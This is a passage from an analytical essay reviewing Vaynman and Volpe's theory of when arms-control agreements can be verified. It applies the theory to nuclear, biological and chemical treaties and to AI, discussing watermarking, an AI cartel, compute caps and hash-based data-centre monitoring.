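A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium, which a country can extract from the spent fuel and use as new fuel or in a weapon. Satellites may locate these facilities but cannot show what happens inside them. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are therefore hard to distinguish. But Vaynman and Volpe rate the technology as low in integration, because it is expensive, has few uses and is usually separate from other industries and military forces.

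The 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has the features they expect of a deal under the detection constraint. It bans countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but lets those countries enrich uranium and extract plutonium if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspections can be thorough without exposing everything in a plant. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, described how inspectors might monitor a centrifuge enrichment plant. They would have constant access to the buildings' perimeter and would measure the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched and leftover uranium coming out. A discrepancy would suggest that the operator was diverting material.

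Vaynman and Volpe cite West German concerns about the treaty as support for their explanation. In 1967 officials in Bonn feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal nuclear technology, but did not mention any danger to the country's wider defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since this would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

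Other scholars, including Coe and Vaynman in an earlier article, emphasise that the superpowers worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressured other countries to join the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe reply that this does not explain why countries could tolerate the inspections. Pressure may be part of the explanation, though, because a country under enough of it will accept inspectors it would rather keep out. Vaynman and Volpe treat the limits that victors imposed on defeated states as neutral evidence for much the same reason.

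The treaty is also only a partial test of the problem, because it does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to allow inspection of their weapons programmes, where the most sensitive secrets are.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the dead zone. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspections. Peaceful and military work can use the same microbes and equipment, so a government can hide a weapons programme inside a medical institute.

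The drafters deliberately left verification out of the Biological Weapons Convention because the Soviet Union would not have accepted the necessary inspections. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States signed anyway because it had already decided to abandon its own biological weapons, saw little military value in them and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union then built a large secret programme. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system, but the effort collapsed in the early 2000s after strong opposition from the biotechnology industry.

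Vaynman and Volpe call this moderate support for the theory and suggest that having no treaty might have been better. The case supports the claim that states cannot verify limits on such a technology, but it counts against the stronger claim that they will not sign any treaty limiting it.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to square with the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores: hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration. Yet they put biotechnology after 1953 in the dead zone and chemicals under the detection constraint, where they count the convention's intrusive inspections as strong support. They argue that governments could persuade the chemical industry to accept inspectors because it was mature, already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets left to protect. This is plausible, but it depends on how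 valuable an industry's secrets are rather than how widely people use its products. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned each technology to a zone after studying the negotiations that the zone was supposed to predict.

The dates are a further difficulty, because commercial secrets can explain the later failure to add inspections to the convention much better than they can explain why it had none in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe treat biotechnology as highly integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But by their own account, its commercial uses expanded rapidly only after a new genetic engineering technique appeared in 1973, a year after countries began signing the convention.

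### How strong is the overall pattern?

Vaynman and Volpe's table of outcomes also makes it possible to count how often states reached any agreement.

| Zone | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 16 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 1 |

States reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology's military and civilian uses were easy to distinguish, but in only four of the 11 where they were not. The effect of integration is much less clear. Among the hard-to-distinguish technologies, states reached agreements on three of the six niche ones and one of the five integrated ones, and reclassifying a single case would change the comparison considerably. Most of the evidence for the disclosure constraint therefore comes from the content of agreements and the records of negotiations.

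The count also overstates the extent of arms control in the disclosure-constraint zone. Three of the zone's 16 episodes involve only limits imposed on defeated states. The agreements on early drones only coordinated export controls and did not limit the members' own forces.

Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves. They checked whether defining a technology differently would change its scores, and they published the scoring rules and case studies, so readers can question individual ratings. They count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone because pickup trucks can carry machine guns and no treaty limits them. But the appendix identifies no attempt to negotiate such a treaty. They rated early firearms and hypersonic vehicles neutral when states had little interest in a deal, and motor vehicles arguably deserve the same rating.

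Cyber weapons also receive a strong rating. They are hard to distinguish because attackers and defenders use the same software to scan networks for weaknesses. The appendix reports that Russia repeatedly proposed a treaty at the United Nations and that the United States consistently opposed it, but it does not show that verification was the reason. The anti-satellite talks are therefore the best-documented failure in the dead zone.

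Vaynman and Volpe argue that rival explanations each leave some failures to cooperate unexplained, though they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. If states refuse limits because a weapon gives them an advantage, it is unclear why they also fail to limit expensive or destabilising weapons when both sides would benefit. If the problem is uncertainty about what a new technology will do, states could write flexible agreements, and they should have less trouble limiting technologies they already understand well.

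Political explanations may also work better for some technologies than for others. Many analysts expect China to reject arms control until its forces match those of the United States. Vaynman and Volpe accept that this may be right, but predict that the type of weapon will still matter after that. If China reaches parity by building more long-range nuclear missiles, civilian uses should be only a minor obstacle to an agreement. If the two countries are competing in cyber weapons or space systems, they expect verification to remain a serious problem even if both governments want limits.

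## Could an agreement on AI be verified, on her argument?

Vaynman and Volpe predicted at the end of their 2023 article that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose will be hidden in the code. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell the difference. But armed forces and companies are building AI into so many other things that governments would worry about what else an inspector might learn from the algorithms. This puts AI in the dead zone, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to stay there even when its military effects are better understood.

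The prediction is an extrapolation, because their data set leaves out supporting technologies and they describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities. Cyber weapons are probably the closest case in the data, but it is unclear whether verification was the reason states failed to agree on limiting them.

Telling military AI from civilian AI may be even harder than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, such as how many neutrons a warhead gives off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent. Even with full access to a system, experts have no generally accepted way to establish what harm it might do.

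Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting states' behaviour instead of their capabilities. States could then watch for the effects of an action without having to know what software a rival has. But they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Behaviour can also be hard to observe. A drone strike may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Victims of cyber attacks often cannot tell who attacked them, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Limits on behaviour would work best for acts that are visible and easy to trace to a government.

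### The AI cartel

In September 2025 Vaynman and Volpe proposed a different approach in "Competition and Collusion", their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. RAND published the collection with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Vaynman and Volpe still think a treaty limiting AI itself would fail, and they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but checking an advanced AI model would probably require the country to disclose the model's algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it.

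Vaynman and Volpe focus instead on how AI will affect other weapons. Warships have been fairly easy to limit partly because observers can recognise them. A warship run by AI needs no crew quarters, and a navy could fit missile launchers to a crewless cargo ship that looked like any other. AI could also shorten the time it takes to convert civilian equipment to military use, because retraining software might take hours. Weapons that states can limit today could therefore move into the dead zone.

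Governments could counteract this by making military AI deliberately different. Vaynman and Volpe offer several preliminary examples of how to do it:

- a digital watermark, which is an identifier embedded in every military system
- special chips, or development on networks cut off from civilian ones
- safety features and decision processes that people can follow and audit, which civilian systems would not need

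States would audit one another's military systems to check that the required features were present and working.

The main weakness is that a missing watermark doesn't prove a system is civilian, although a watermark can show that a system is military. A state that wanted to cheat would leave out the watermark and call the system commercial software. Inspectors could catch it only by examining civilian systems, access that governments refuse in the dead zone. Special chips would help only if armed forces could not also use ordinary ones.

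Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range missiles as a precedent, since missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart after governments chose to build and base them differently. But governments put missiles in silos to protect them and designed space rockets to carry heavy loads, so the visible difference was a by-product of choices that were useful in themselves. A watermark has no such military benefit, and an army that wants to use the best commercial models has a reason to avoid separate military ones.

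#### Who would join

A small group of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could do this alone, because AI development is too widespread. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports. A deal between Washington and Beijing would also be too narrow, since it would leave out the European Union and the companies that develop most of the technology.

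The idea builds on a 2015 article in which Coe and Vaynman explained the nuclear nonproliferation regime as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, rival superpowers that worked together to make it harder for other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Exporting countries later reinforced this through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed common rules for its members and stricter ones for outsiders. India could not buy sensitive nuclear technology from members until it won an exemption in 2008.

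The AI cartel would treat outsiders similarly. Countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from its members would have to adopt its standards. This would work only if they couldn't get good AI elsewhere, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that the technology is too widespread for one country to withhold. A group that included China would control more of the supply, but it could not recall models that developers had already released for anyone to download.

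The nuclear comparison also fits the AI cartel's members less well than it fits the outsiders. The recognised nuclear powers could keep inspectors out of their own weapons programmes, but the cartel's leading members would have to let rivals audit some of their most advanced weapons.

#### Why companies might comply

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join mainly for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified products, as they do for wood approved by the Forest Stewardship Council. Companies also fear exclusion from markets. The American chemical industry, for example, faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Finally, governments can make compliance cheaper. Under the Kimberley Process, which certifies that diamonds do not finance rebel groups, states provide customs checks that companies could not carry out themselves.

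Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could make the standards a condition of military contracts. That would give a company a good reason to watermark the systems it sells to an army, but a weaker reason to accept foreign auditors. Unlike the mature chemical industry, which Vaynman and Volpe thought could tolerate inspectors, AI companies still have many secrets to protect.

In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe set out when the incentive to cheat would be low enough for the cartel to work. A state must not be able to keep a secret lead for long, and the lead must not be worth much. In particular, the first country to develop artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can match people in most economically valuable work, must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. The rules must also not expose corporate information that would weaken the participants. They acknowledge that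 no one would agree to cooperate if these assumptions were badly wrong.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. The disclosure fits Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that companies will publicise breakthroughs. But the case also casts some doubt on their argument, because a government that found the same flaws first could have kept them secret and used them.

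### Limiting compute instead

An agreement could cap all large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, whether military or civilian. An inspector would then need to know how large a run was, but not what the model was for. In the invented figures used earlier for the four zones, making a widely used technology easy to distinguish cuts the cost of inspection from 12 to 3, against a benefit of 10. The benefit would probably be smaller here, though, because a cap would hold back civilian AI too.

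A compute cap would also miss some of the weapons that concern Vaynman and Volpe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for computations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but note that much smaller models may be enough for narrow military tasks. A cap is therefore better suited to slowing the development of the most capable general models than to controlling drones.

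Daley considers a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. It would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without capping it.

In Daley's view, compute falls between missiles and biotechnology. Like a missile silo, a large data centre is a physical installation that is hard to hide, and it needs a lot of power and cooling. But like a biotechnology plant, it can do many kinds of work, and the same chips may serve a company's customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

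Daley therefore proposes "filterability", which requires that monitoring equipment separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. This extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single tool to the whole system of inspections. It is also stricter, because disclosures that are harmless individually can be revealing together. For example, reports that each confirm only that a run was within the limit would still show how often a laboratory trains new models.

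Daley warns of a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI analysis speeds this up because it extracts more from the same data. Filterability could slow the cycle, but he calls it a conjecture that such a system would work against a determined state.

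The size of a training run may also become a poor guide to what a model can do. More efficient methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and a finished model can do more if it uses more computation when it answers. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. Research ideas are much harder to monitor than data centres, so a broader agreement would bring back the problems that a compute limit avoids.

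### How to check without seeing the secrets

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers can spread a training run over many small sites and that armed forces use AI for secret work. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, expecting verification to remain limited even after five years of work. These findings fit Vaynman and Volpe's view of military AI but conflict with their claim that governing advanced models must expose the models' contents.

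The method they describe relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. While a data centre runs, equipment there sends hashes of its code, inputs and results to the other state. That state can later challenge some of the records, and the operator must then supply the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Computers there check the data against the hashes, test whether the work complied with the agreement, and release only the verdict.

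In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed equipment to produce the hashes. Their device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. The device also changes the timing of messages and rewrites parts of their headers, because an operator might otherwise use either to hide the results of a secret computation.

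Inspectors would not need to check every record. If a share *p* of the records is false and they test *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With one false record in every thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of detection.

This is the best answer so far to the problem in Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it gives the monitored state direct control over what leaves the building. But Cankaya and colleagues present a design and an estimate of its feasibility, not a working device. The design is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but does not directly prevent the work. It also depends on inspectors being able to reproduce AI computations closely, which is difficult because the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs.

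Other proposals differ mainly in which equipment the two sides must trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each state repeat the declared work on computers it trusts, under controls that protect the data, and compare the results. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that special chips could certify that a run met the agreed limits without revealing its exact size. Harack and colleagues expect new features of this kind to take several years to reach enough chips, but think equipment outside the chip might be ready in months.

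A meter on the power supply would be simpler, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it reveals little by itself. They took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much work an operator could hide. The energy needed for each operation depends on choices the operator controls, such as the number format, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. The amount of work an operator could hide fell sharply when inspectors could rerun the declared work, which requires more access than reading a meter.

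None of this equipment would detect a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the part of the system where detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of finding cheating at a declared site but a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret one, their chance of catching a cheat is effectively 30 per cent. States would have to rely on satellites, intelligence services and whistleblowers to look for hidden sites.

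In Coe and Vaynman's model, a 30 per cent chance of detection could still be enough, since the earlier example with invented numbers required only about 12 per cent. But the required chance rises with the gain from successful cheating, so it would be much higher if a short lead in AI brought a lasting advantage. Detection would also have to come early because, as Daley notes, it is little use as a warning once a state has trained and copied the forbidden model. Checking hashes weeks later could prove that a state had broken the agreement, but it wouldn't undo the violation.

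"Competition and Collusion" mentions technical attempts to reduce disclosure only in a footnote. At least for compute limits, the newer designs weaken its claim that the security risks of transparency "inevitably outweigh" the benefits, but they do not refute it, because no one has yet shown that such a system can withstand a hostile government.

### The case against any agreement

Some critics think better verification would be irrelevant. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China supports controls because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would make sure its companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They think the United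 States should instead deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible.

The difference between the legal systems is a problem for an agreement that relies on trust, which is why Vaynman would expect an agreement to include intensive monitoring. The harder question is whether the leading country would want a deal. Daley concedes that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring. In that case, better inspection equipment would not produce an agreement.

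Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a strong objection to rules about what a model is for, and it closely matches Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning. It is less convincing against limits on the amount of computation. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not monitor that either, but they don't explain why.

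Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires some of the same capabilities as verifying an agreement. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. Closing these gaps would also make it easier to detect secret data centres. If governments can't close them, denial will be less effective too. However, a leaky export ban can still slow a rival down, while a treaty that only one side obeys could leave that side worse off.

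In July 2025, the United States published a plan for winning the AI race, while China called for international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the organization as a way for Beijing to set the rules.
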